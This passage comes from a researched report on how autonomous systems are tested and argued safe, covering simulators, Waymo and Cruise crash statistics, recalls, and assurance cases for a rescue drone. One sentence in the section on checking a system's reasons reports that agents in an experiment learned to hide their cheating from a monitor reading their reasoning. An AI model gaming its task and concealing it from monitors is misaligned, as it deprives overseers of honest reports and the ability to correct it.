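Simulation is most valuable for missions that nobody can fly, so testers have no live results to compare with the simulated ones. The clearest example is the Joint Simulation Environment, which the Pentagon used to test the F-35 fighter. Pilots sit in simulated cockpits and fight computer-generated enemies. According to DOT&E's 2023 *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the scenarios contained modern threat systems not available on open-air ranges. The head of DOT&E later wrote that the simulator allowed realistic scenarios with dense threats that testers could not have completed in the open air. Testers had already finished the open-air missions in June 2021.

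The simulator was not ready for another two years. In 2020, DOT&E had already described it as more than three years late. An F-35 committee accredited it "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. It still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements, some in the models of the aircraft and the threats. DOT&E reviewed the measures for coping with these deficiencies and judged that the tests would be adequate. That month, crews completed all 64 planned trials: 11 of defence against aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles, and 31 of combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

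DOT&E's final report of February 2024 is classified, so outsiders can't see how closely simulated missions matched flown ones. Testers could compare the two only for threats that exist on the ranges, so even a close match wouldn't show that the models stay accurate against denser and more modern defences. The argument that they do has to be based on intelligence about the enemy's equipment and on tests of individual parts.

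Software updates can make a simulator out of date. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal 2025, explains that tests of the next software version need a new model of the aircraft. Engineers began to install that model in August 2024 and planned to have it accredited in fiscal 2027, although the software first flew in 2021. Testers can't safely assume that the old model is close enough, because in fiscal 2025 they wrote 17 deficiency reports on the new software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. A drone whose developers retrain its detector every month would change too fast for this process, unless the simulator could run the new detector directly and only the simulated world needed validation.

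### An aircraft that predicts its own result

Before launching a drone, an operator wants to know whether the mission will succeed in the current wind. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) had a simulated aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan predict this by simulating its mission before take-off.

The researchers first trained a neural network on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements to predict how the aircraft would respond to each action. A planner used these predictions to choose the aircraft's movements. The mission was to visit as many of six targets as possible in 60 seconds while saving battery and not crashing. They simulated the mission 25 times in calm air and 25 times in a steady wind of about 7 metres a second.

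| Outcome, mean and standard deviation | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% ± 23 | 27% ± 23 |
| Time to first target | 17 s ± 4 | 16 s ± 8 |
| Targets visited | 3 ± 0 | 2.5 ± 1 |

The operator chooses a minimum result t, such as three targets, and the software converts the 25 results into a score from −1 to 1:

U = Σ P(x) × (x − t + 1), over results x that reach t

L = Σ P(x) × (t − x), over results x that fall short

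score = (U − L) / (U + L).

The 25 windy missions would have about the published mean and spread if the aircraft visited four targets in 3 missions, three in 10, two in 8, one in 3 and none in 1. With these counts and a minimum of three targets (t = 3), U is 0.64 and L is 0.68, so the score is −0.03, which the software would report as "fair". The score gives more weight to results further from the minimum, so it is not the probability of reaching three targets. The aircraft reaches at least three in 13 of the 25 simulations, or 52 per cent.

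Conlon and colleagues' aircraft reported "very good" confidence for three or more targets in calm air and an even chance in wind. It reported "very bad" confidence for four or more targets in both conditions. An operator who needed three targets could therefore wait for the wind to drop.

The experiment shows that the score changes sensibly with wind, but not that the forecasts are accurate, because the researchers flew no live missions and did not compare the forecasts with a separate set of missions. Even the "very good" forecast is based on only 25 simulations. Any fault in the simulator, including a hazard it omits, also carries over to the forecast.

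Testers could check such forecasts by recording one before each live flight. If the rescue drone predicts a 90 per cent chance of success before each of 50 flights but finds the hiker on only 35, its forecasts are too high, and the operator should stop relying on them until engineers correct them. Testers would have to repeat the check after retraining.

Forecasting is harder during a flight. Simulating the 25 missions took about 47 seconds on a laptop, which is acceptable before take-off but would take up most of a 60-second mission. If the wind rises halfway through, a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover while it computes a new forecast.

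## Evidence from deployed fleets

A fleet in service encounters hazards that nobody thought to simulate, as often as they really occur. The largest public record comes from the driverless taxi company Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

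### How to compare a fleet with human drivers

The comparison needs the number of crashes and miles driven for each side. Analysts have to make several choices to get these numbers, and each can change the result.

The fleet's exposure is the miles it drove with nobody behind the wheel. Miles with a safety driver do not count, because the driver may have prevented crashes. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other American operators do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

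Comparing a fleet with human drivers requires a definition of a crash that works for both. Counting every contact would be unfair to the fleet, because its sensors register bumps that a human driver would not report to the police. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes involving any injury, an inflated airbag, or a serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault.

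A comparison of fleet and human crash rates must count the same unit for both. Police record a collision between two private cars as one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a private car adds only one crashed vehicle to the fleet's record. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. An analyst who compared a fleet's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

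Human crash rates vary widely between places. For serious crashes, Waymo's benchmark is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights the human rate in each small area by its own driving there:

expected crashes = Σ (Waymo's miles in area i) × (human crashes per mile in area i).

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and split their driving equally between them. The citywide average is four. A taxi fleet that does 80 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2. Waymo (2025) reports in its release notes that adjusting for where its taxis drive raised the human benchmark by 18 per cent for airbag crashes and 29 per cent for injury crashes, on data through July 2024. The benchmark also excludes freeways. Crash rates are higher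 late at night, but the benchmark can't adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

Human drivers do not report every crash. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the reported injury rate for human drivers by 0.68. It does not adjust the rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported.

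### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo's crash counts can be calculated from the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, both of which are on its website. If *E* is the expected number of serious crashes, then 0.948 × *E* = 55, so *E* is about 58 and Waymo had three. The same calculation works for the other outcomes. The intervals below allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human benchmark as exact. The benchmark's random error should be small because it comes from billions of miles.

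| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The injury figure depends more on adjustments to the benchmark than on chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number falls to about 696 and the reduction to 74 per cent. If matching by place still raises the benchmark by 29 per cent, removing that adjustment too leaves a reduction of about 66 per cent. Both adjustments are sensible, but even without them Waymo had far fewer injury crashes than expected. For serious crashes, the benchmark would have to be 19 times too high for Waymo's record to be only average.

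The count of three serious crashes is uncertain because Waymo takes severity from police reports, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. An earlier Waymo release gave a reduction of 92 per cent over 170 million miles, a distance reported by Hawkins in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. That implies three serious crashes against 38 expected, so the count did not rise over the next 100 million miles. Missing police reports may explain some of this. Luck may too, since a fleet with an unchanged crash rate would drive that far without a serious crash about one time in six. If police reports later added five serious crashes, the reduction would be 86 per cent.

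A more basic objection is that the human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the service, if the taxis replace average driving. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver needs a different benchmark, but no public data cover ride-hailing drivers' crashes and mileage for the same outcomes. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and a study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly accounts for this by including a comparison with recent models. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

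### The insurance institute's count

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the written accounts of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. An inflated airbag counted as reportable, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they classed 22 per cent as reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars.

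According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. This implies that human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be between about 59 and 75 per cent. The city results differ from Waymo's own by much more than chance would explain.

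| City | Fewer injury crashes (Waymo, to June 2026) | Fewer police-reportable crashes (IIHS, 2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 84% | 4% more |

The Austin figure rests on a small sample, because Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024. The San Francisco figure is harder to explain. The two columns measure different things, since many police-reportable crashes injure nobody. According to Waymo's release notes, Californian police records also leave out many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look better than they are. But these omissions can't fully explain the San Francisco figure, because they apply to Los Angeles too.

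When IIHS counted only injury crashes, it found 81 per cent fewer, almost the same as Waymo's figure of 82 per cent. This agreement is reassuring because IIHS chose its own definition of a crash and coded the reports itself. The method probably favours human drivers, since it counts every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were. However, the two results are not fully independent, because both rely on mileage data and crash reports from Waymo.

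### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. In Waymo's record to June 2026, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For crashes with pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. For front-to-rear collisions, they are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48 per cent, and these collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

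These differences have lasted even though Waymo has changed its software and entered new areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported a 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes at intersections after 56.7 million miles. The reduction was still 96 per cent after 271 million miles.

In rear-end crashes, other drivers usually hit the automated car. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

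Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles instead of their crash rates. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it can cover every company that reports to NHTSA. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. These ratios can't show whether driverless or human-driven vehicles crash more often, since a fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes only because it had many crashes of other kinds.

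Jang also used quasi-induced exposure, which treats being hit from behind as a rough measure of how much a vehicle drives. Among human drivers, every rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1. For driverless cars, it was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Abrupt braking by these cars would cause more collisions from behind and make the ratio misleadingly low. The IIHS rates suggest that braking is not the main reason for the low ratio, because Waymo's cars were struck less often per mile than human-driven ones. Dividing those rates, 0.09 by 0.60, gives a similar ratio of 0.15.

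Jang found three ways to misread the federal crash data. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator, so an analyst who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Companies also tow their cars after minor damage, such as to a sensor, so a tow does not mean that a crash was severe. Finally, 52 per cent of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often human and driverless crashes cause an injury. Waymo points out that airbags inflate even in empty cars, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that caused an injury.

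Teoh and colleagues warn that people can't keep reading every report as fleets grow. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read them instead. Its classification of crash type matched the reports' structured fields 74 per cent of the time. But it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The companies write the accounts, and the model's classifications tended to reflect their point of view despite instructions to use only the geometry of the impact.

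### What companies must report

US crash-reporting rules changed partway through Waymo's record. Until June 2025, companies had to report any crash that involved an engaged automated driving system and caused any property damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, narrowed that requirement. Companies must still report every crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is struck, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle is towed. They must report other crashes if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. If it isn't, they must report the crash only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

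Under the new threshold, whether a minor collision must be reported can depend on which vehicle hit the other. Waymo must report a crash in which one of its cars taps a parked car and does $300 of damage, but not one in which another driver does the same to a stationary Waymo. No human benchmark follows this rule, so Waymo stopped publishing a comparison for all property damage. An analyst who compared raw crash reports from 2024 and 2026 would see an improvement that came partly from the change in reporting rules.

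The wording also leaves a small gap for injuries. Suppose another driver bumps a stationary Waymo and does $500 of damage, and a passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital. That crash meets none of the reporting criteria. Waymo does not expect the change to affect its injury counts, and it may report such crashes anyway. The gap can't explain the fall in airbag crashes, because companies must always report those.

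IIHS and others want NHTSA to collect better data. NHTSA replies in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It declined to require mileage or near-miss reports because they would add to the burden on companies, though it can still request mileage during an investigation. This is a defensible way to find defects, but the public can compare a fleet with human drivers only if the company chooses to release its mileage.

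### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure and does not compare them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with no deaths must drive 275 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the national rate for human drivers. Waymo has nearly driven that far, but a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo has instead simulated fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of the simulator.

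A safety record from five cities is also uncertain evidence about a sixth. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis, after 5.4 million miles there. The data were enough to show fewer injury and airbag crashes than with human drivers, but not fewer serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance. Waymo had none, but cars only as safe as human drivers would also have had none 30 per cent of the time. By the end of June the expected number had risen to about 1.9, and the probability of seeing none had fallen to 15 per cent.

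Insurers have to set a price before a city has any record at all. They use credibility theory, which combines the local crash rate with the rate elsewhere:

estimated rate = *Z* × (local rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (rate elsewhere).

The weight *Z* on the local crash rate rises from 0 towards 1 as local miles accumulate, and rises faster if crash rates differ a lot between cities. Suppose a fleet averages 0.7 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere and has two in its first million miles in a new city. With a *Z* of 0.2, the estimate for the new city is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.96 injury crashes per million miles.

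Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, fitted a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. The weights on the four cities' own records ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so each record contributed less than half of its city's estimate. The model also gives more weight to data from similar cities, estimating similarity from features such as road layout and population density. Jang calculates that it would take data from about 12 cities to show that this works better than simpler methods. Weighting can't make up for conditions missing from the data. None of Waymo's cities has much snow, so its record is almost no help in estimating crash risk during a Minneapolis winter.

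The record also doesn't describe any single version of the software. Waymo pools the miles of all its versions, which assumes that later ones are no worse. Waymo defends this by noting that researchers often group several versions, or even several manufacturers, when they assess a safety technology. Pooled data can show whether the technology has reduced crashes so far, but not whether a recent update made the software less safe.

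Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to draw some conclusions about a single software version. A version that drives 16 million miles in four weeks would have 11 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate, while human drivers would have about 60 over the same distance. That is enough data to distinguish the new version from human drivers, but not from the old version. Waymo would need roughly 45 million miles, or 11 weeks, to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that an update had raised injury crashes by half.

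### Trips completed and roads blocked

A taxi's mission is to take a passenger to the right place, in reasonable time, without harming anyone. A crash rate measures only the harm. A fleet could improve its crash rate by refusing every difficult trip, and the rate would not worsen if a car stopped halfway and left its passenger at the roadside. For outsiders to calculate a mission success rate, Waymo would have to publish the number of trips requested, started and completed, and how often its remote staff helped.

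Crash rates also leave out obstruction. Hawkins reports that safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, and describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin. Blocking an ambulance may lead to a death, but it would not appear in the crash data because NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact. When a Waymo brakes suddenly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the company must report the crash if anyone alleges that its car contributed. But Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison with human drivers, because police databases don't count human-driven cars that made no contact.

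These omissions do not make the injury figures wrong. A city could measure obstruction separately, for example in minutes of blocked lanes per thousand trips or minutes of delay to emergency vehicles. It would also need the same figures for human-driven vehicles, which also double-park and break down.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's failures on freeways show that a fleet can have a good crash rate and still have a serious fault. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, the company's safety committee began a review in late April 2026, after six incidents in which cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and considered seven more incidents in May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software may have made a decision error by giving too much priority to avoiding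 other hazards, or a sensing error by failing to recognise the construction zone.

Waymo began updating the software of all 3,871 affected cars on 16 June. In November, California barred its cars from freeways. State officials said that three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still developing a remedy for. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

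Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, so these incidents left its crash rate unchanged. The lack of crashes is weak evidence that the fault was harmless. Even if each entry into a construction zone had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious crash, there would be an 88 per cent chance that none of the 13 incidents from the spring caused one. The published comparison, which shows an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too little on freeways, so it provides no evidence about freeway closures.

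Entries into closed lanes are an intermediate outcome, and they revealed the fault long before the crash rate could have. Other recalls followed the same pattern. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that sometimes let its cars start moving again while a school bus still had its stop signals on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. These conditions make up a tiny share of the miles driven, so a car can handle them badly and still perform very well on average.

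### What Cruise's crash count missed

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, also had good averages. In April 2023 it reported 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

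Engineers at the consultancy Exponent, working for the law firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, so it pulled over to get out of traffic. A crash count would record one serious injury that began with a human driver's mistake. The log also shows a separate failure by the car, which moved when it should have stayed still. Tests of collision avoidance would not reveal that fault, because it appeared only after a collision.

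In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that its software would cause a similar crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven about 5 million driverless miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance is only 5 to 39 per cent. Cruise's earlier record was therefore almost no evidence that its cars would behave safely after hitting someone. If engineers had anticipated that situation, they could have staged it with a dummy on a test track in an afternoon.

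The crash also showed that records companies write themselves can leave out important facts. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Two years later, NHTSA declined to require independent checks of crash reports. The agency argued that such checks would delay urgent information, and that it already compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints.

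### A helicopter over smooth sand

A long operating record may not predict how a system will perform in new conditions, even if no part of the system was learned from data. NASA's Ingenuity, a small helicopter that reached Mars in 2021, was built for up to five flights and made 72. It estimated its motion with hand-designed software that tracked pebbles and other features in images from a downward-facing camera. Engineers designed the software for flat ground with plenty of texture.

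By January 2024, the Ingenuity helicopter had reached a region of steep, almost featureless sand ripples. It made an emergency landing on its 71st flight. The 72nd was meant to be a short vertical hop to work out its position. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track. Investigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded that the helicopter had probably landed while moving sideways too fast, and that the hard impact on a slope had snapped its rotor blades.

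If the first 71 flights had been independent trials in unchanging conditions, they would have supported a claim that at least 96 per cent of flights end without a crash. But most were over ground with more texture, so they were poor evidence about flights over smooth sand. The number of features the camera tracked on each flight would have been a better guide, because it could fall towards the minimum while every flight still counted as a success.

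## Combining the evidence into a case for deployment

A rescue service deciding whether to use the drone might have test flights, detector scores, simulations and another team's operating record. Tate (2019) warns in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". An assurance case makes the argument by setting out what the service claims about the drone, which evidence supports each claim, and why that evidence is enough.

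### A case for the hiker search

An assurance case starts with a top claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote assurance-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, point out that "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. A more useful top claim would be that the drone, with flight software 4.1 and detector 3.2, is fit to search for a lost adult by day while an operator watches. This claim excludes night searches because the drone found only 8 of 20 hikers on windy nights.

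| Supporting claim | Main evidence | A doubt that could defeat it | What could answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone finds at least 80% of hikers | 38 successes in 40 daylight flights | The service chose daylight after seeing the results | 30 new daylight flights with at most two failures |
| It stays in its permitted area | Checks of the hand-written boundary program, and flight logs | Cliffs reflect satellite signals, so the drone misjudges its position | Flights beside cliffs with a separate position recorder |
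| It injures a bystander on fewer than one flight in a million | Failure rates of its parts, and a parachute | One battery fault could stop both the motors and the parachute | A separate battery for the parachute |
| The operator notices errors and takes over in time | Trials with real operators and a simulated drone | Operators pay less attention after months without an error | Planted faults in training flights all year |
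| The other four claims stay true in service | A ban on untested updates, and monitoring | Hikers start wearing a new kind of jacket | Monthly checks on images from recent searches |

Bloomfield and colleagues call such doubts defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a series of missed hikers in dark jackets. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Taken alone, 38 successes in 40 flights support a success rate of about 85 per cent. But a service that picks the best conditions after the test will tend to pick those where luck improved the results, so it needs new flights. A drone with a true success rate of 95 per cent on daylight searches would pass the 30-flight test 81 per cent of the time.

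Mission outcomes can support the first claim almost on their own. They also provide evidence about the boundary and the operator, because every flight tests both. They are not enough to support the injury claim, because 30 flights without an injury rule out only injury rates above about one in ten flights. That claim depends on the parachute and on what engineers know about the drone's parts. Past missions also can't support the last claim, because they don't show what a future update will do.

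The case must also explain why the five claims together establish the top claim. A drone that kept a rescue helicopter from landing could still satisfy all five. Bloomfield and colleagues list omitted hazards among the common sources of doubt, along with personal bias and limited test coverage. They suggest trying to refute the claim by building a counter-case. The rescue service could ask someone who doesn't work for the developer to write one.

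Adding claims also reduces confidence in the whole. If engineers are 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 77 per cent sure (0.95⁵) that all five are true. If the doubts are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to calculate confidence is still a research topic, and the Department of Defense guidebook lists it, along with the time required, among the method's difficulties. A list of the remaining doubts is probably more useful to the rescue service than a single percentage.

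### Are good results enough?

If the drone passes its 30 new flights, then on one view the service has the evidence that matters most. People get driving licences by showing that they can drive, without any test of how their brains recognise a stop sign. Saripalli (2018), who develops autonomous shuttles, made an early case for testing self-driving cars in this way. American rules treat drivers and cars separately, but a self-driving car is both. Fortune (2024) describes a similar proposal by Henry Liu of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan. Liu's test would include a left turn without a green arrow, a stop sign, and a small pedestrian crossing the road.

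The argument for this view is statistical. If the test missions are a fair sample of real ones, the success rate applies to real missions however the machine makes its decisions. A tester can therefore estimate that rate by counting the missions in which the machine finds the hiker, without understanding its neural network.

Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, argues that testers can't sample every situation where an autonomous system might have to make a decision. Tate therefore wants evidence that the system acts for the right reasons, because those reasons would also apply in untested situations. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it or to recognise it as a tree. It may also have treated trees as passable, planned a bad path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. How the vehicle would behave in another forest depends on which of these happened,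 so Tate proposes recording the machine's internal processing as well as its results. A certifying authority would then license the system for defined conditions, using evidence collected throughout its development and use.

Porter and colleagues, also at IDA, show how good test results can mislead. Many roads have a kerb or bank at the edge, so a car trained on them might learn to detect the rise in the ground instead of the edge itself. It would pass every test on those roads but drive off a cliff, where the ground doesn't rise.

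The same thing could happen in the hiker search. A volunteer who walks to a hiding place in the snow leaves tracks. A detector that has learned to recognise tracks could find the volunteer on every test flight but miss a hiker whose tracks are covered by fresh snow.

Both sides could accept these examples. A test with enough untracked snow would expose the fault through outcomes alone, so the cliff and the tracks are failures of sampling. The two sides disagree about how often testers can get a fair sample. Testers may come close for daylight searches in one mountain range, but they can't for rare hazards or when an opponent picks the conditions.

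### What a driving examiner assumes

A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. For example, someone who stops for a child in a raincoat will also stop for a child in a dinosaur costume, so the examiner doesn't need to test both. Porter and colleagues warn against assuming that a machine has this kind of common sense. The engineer Philip Koopman points out in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) that a licence also requires a minimum age, as a rough guarantee of mature judgement, and that nobody knows how to check whether a machine is "old enough to drive".

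Examiners can also draw on the records of millions of people who passed similar tests. A new machine has no such predecessors.

In *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (University of Michigan, 2015), Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle considered whether self-driving cars could earn licences in stages, as young drivers do in many places. A teenager who drives by day gains skills that also help at night. They argued that a self-driving car's experience in one set of conditions does not improve its performance in conditions that need different hardware or software. That claim is too strong for some learned systems. Toyota's robots, for example, did better on some new tasks after training on hundreds of others. But a car with fixed software doesn't improve just by driving, and testers can't assume that what a car learned by day will work at night.

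In one respect, the analogy understates the evidence available for machines. A new human driver has no driving record, but a new car in a fleet can run software that has already driven millions of miles. Waymo's crash record is far better evidence than any driving test, at least for similar roads and software.

Koopman argues that a road test is helpful, but that its purpose is to confirm that careful engineering worked as intended. Liu concedes that no test could prevent every crash. A road test therefore makes sense as a minimum requirement that can keep an obviously bad machine off the road.

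### Can anyone check the reasons?

A system's reasons for its decisions would do more to support the case for deployment if engineers could identify them reliably. Tate's briefing describes PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car directly from camera images. Researchers worked out which pixels most affected its steering, and found that the network almost ignored the road surface and relied on features that indicated which areas were not road. This finding is useful, but it doesn't tell engineers what the car would do beside a cliff.

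Another reason for caution is that agents in a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues learned to hide their cheating from a monitor that read their reasoning. Those were software agents, whereas an image detector produces no written reasoning to monitor. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to an image won't change a detector's output. But *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that such proofs don't yet scale to the networks in many industrial systems. The changes a proof covers may also bear little resemblance to those that occur outdoors.

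A more practical approach is to use a supposed reason to make a prediction, then test it. Porter and colleagues advise testers to look for behaviour they can't predict, even when it is good, because a surprise shows that they have misunderstood how the system decides. If engineers believe that the drone's hiker detector recognises the shape of a body, they should predict equal success with and without tracks in the snow. If the drone finds 19 of 20 volunteers with tracks and 9 of 20 without, the engineers' explanation is wrong.

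This checks reasons through outcomes and needs no access to the network. It works only for explanations that somebody has thought of, though.

I would rely mostly on outcomes to support claims about conditions that the tests sampled well. Claims about rare harms or untested conditions also need reasons, which are much easier to establish for a short boundary program than for a learned detector. If engineers can't establish those reasons, the service should narrow the claim.

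### Arguing for a learned detector

The detector still needs its own part of the case. Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, developed a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of the argument. Their worked example is a detector that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car.

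| Stage | Stop-sign detector | Hiker detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the safety requirements | Detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, with false detections in under 1% of frames and position errors under 1.2 metres | Detect 93% of the hikers it flies over |
| 2. Translate them for the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage | A minimum detection rate on each kind of terrain |
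| 3. Justify the data | Remove German signs that British roads don't have, and add synthetic images of heavy rain | Include snow without tracks |
| 4. Justify the training | Record why developers chose this model over other candidates | The same |
| 5. Verify the model | Test it on difficult images that its developers have not seen | Test it on valleys that its developers have not seen |
| 6. Justify deployment | Check that it still meets the safety requirements inside the car | Fly it |

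The translation in stage 2 is easy to get wrong. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and position errors in one number, so good performance on one type of error could hide poor performance on another. AMLAS therefore requires developers to show that any model reaching 0.90 also meets all three original requirements.

Those requirements also depend on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a false detection rate of 1 per cent would produce 360 false detections of stop signs an hour. If the car brakes only after three detections in a row, and errors are independent from frame to frame, the rate falls to about one false stop every 28 hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign could cause a false detection in every frame. The argument has to cover the braking software and persistent errors as well as the detector's score.

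AMLAS makes such gaps easier to find because each step needs a written justification. But it assumes that engineers have already identified the system's hazards correctly. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, not for large language models, so it would not fully cover a drone flown by a general-purpose AI model. The stop-sign example shows how to build the argument, but it doesn't show that systems with such arguments have fewer accidents.

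### Updating confidence during a mission

An operator can't tell from an assurance case written before deployment whether its assumptions hold at a given moment during operation. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) addresses this with assurance measures, which estimate the probability that a claim is true while the system is running.

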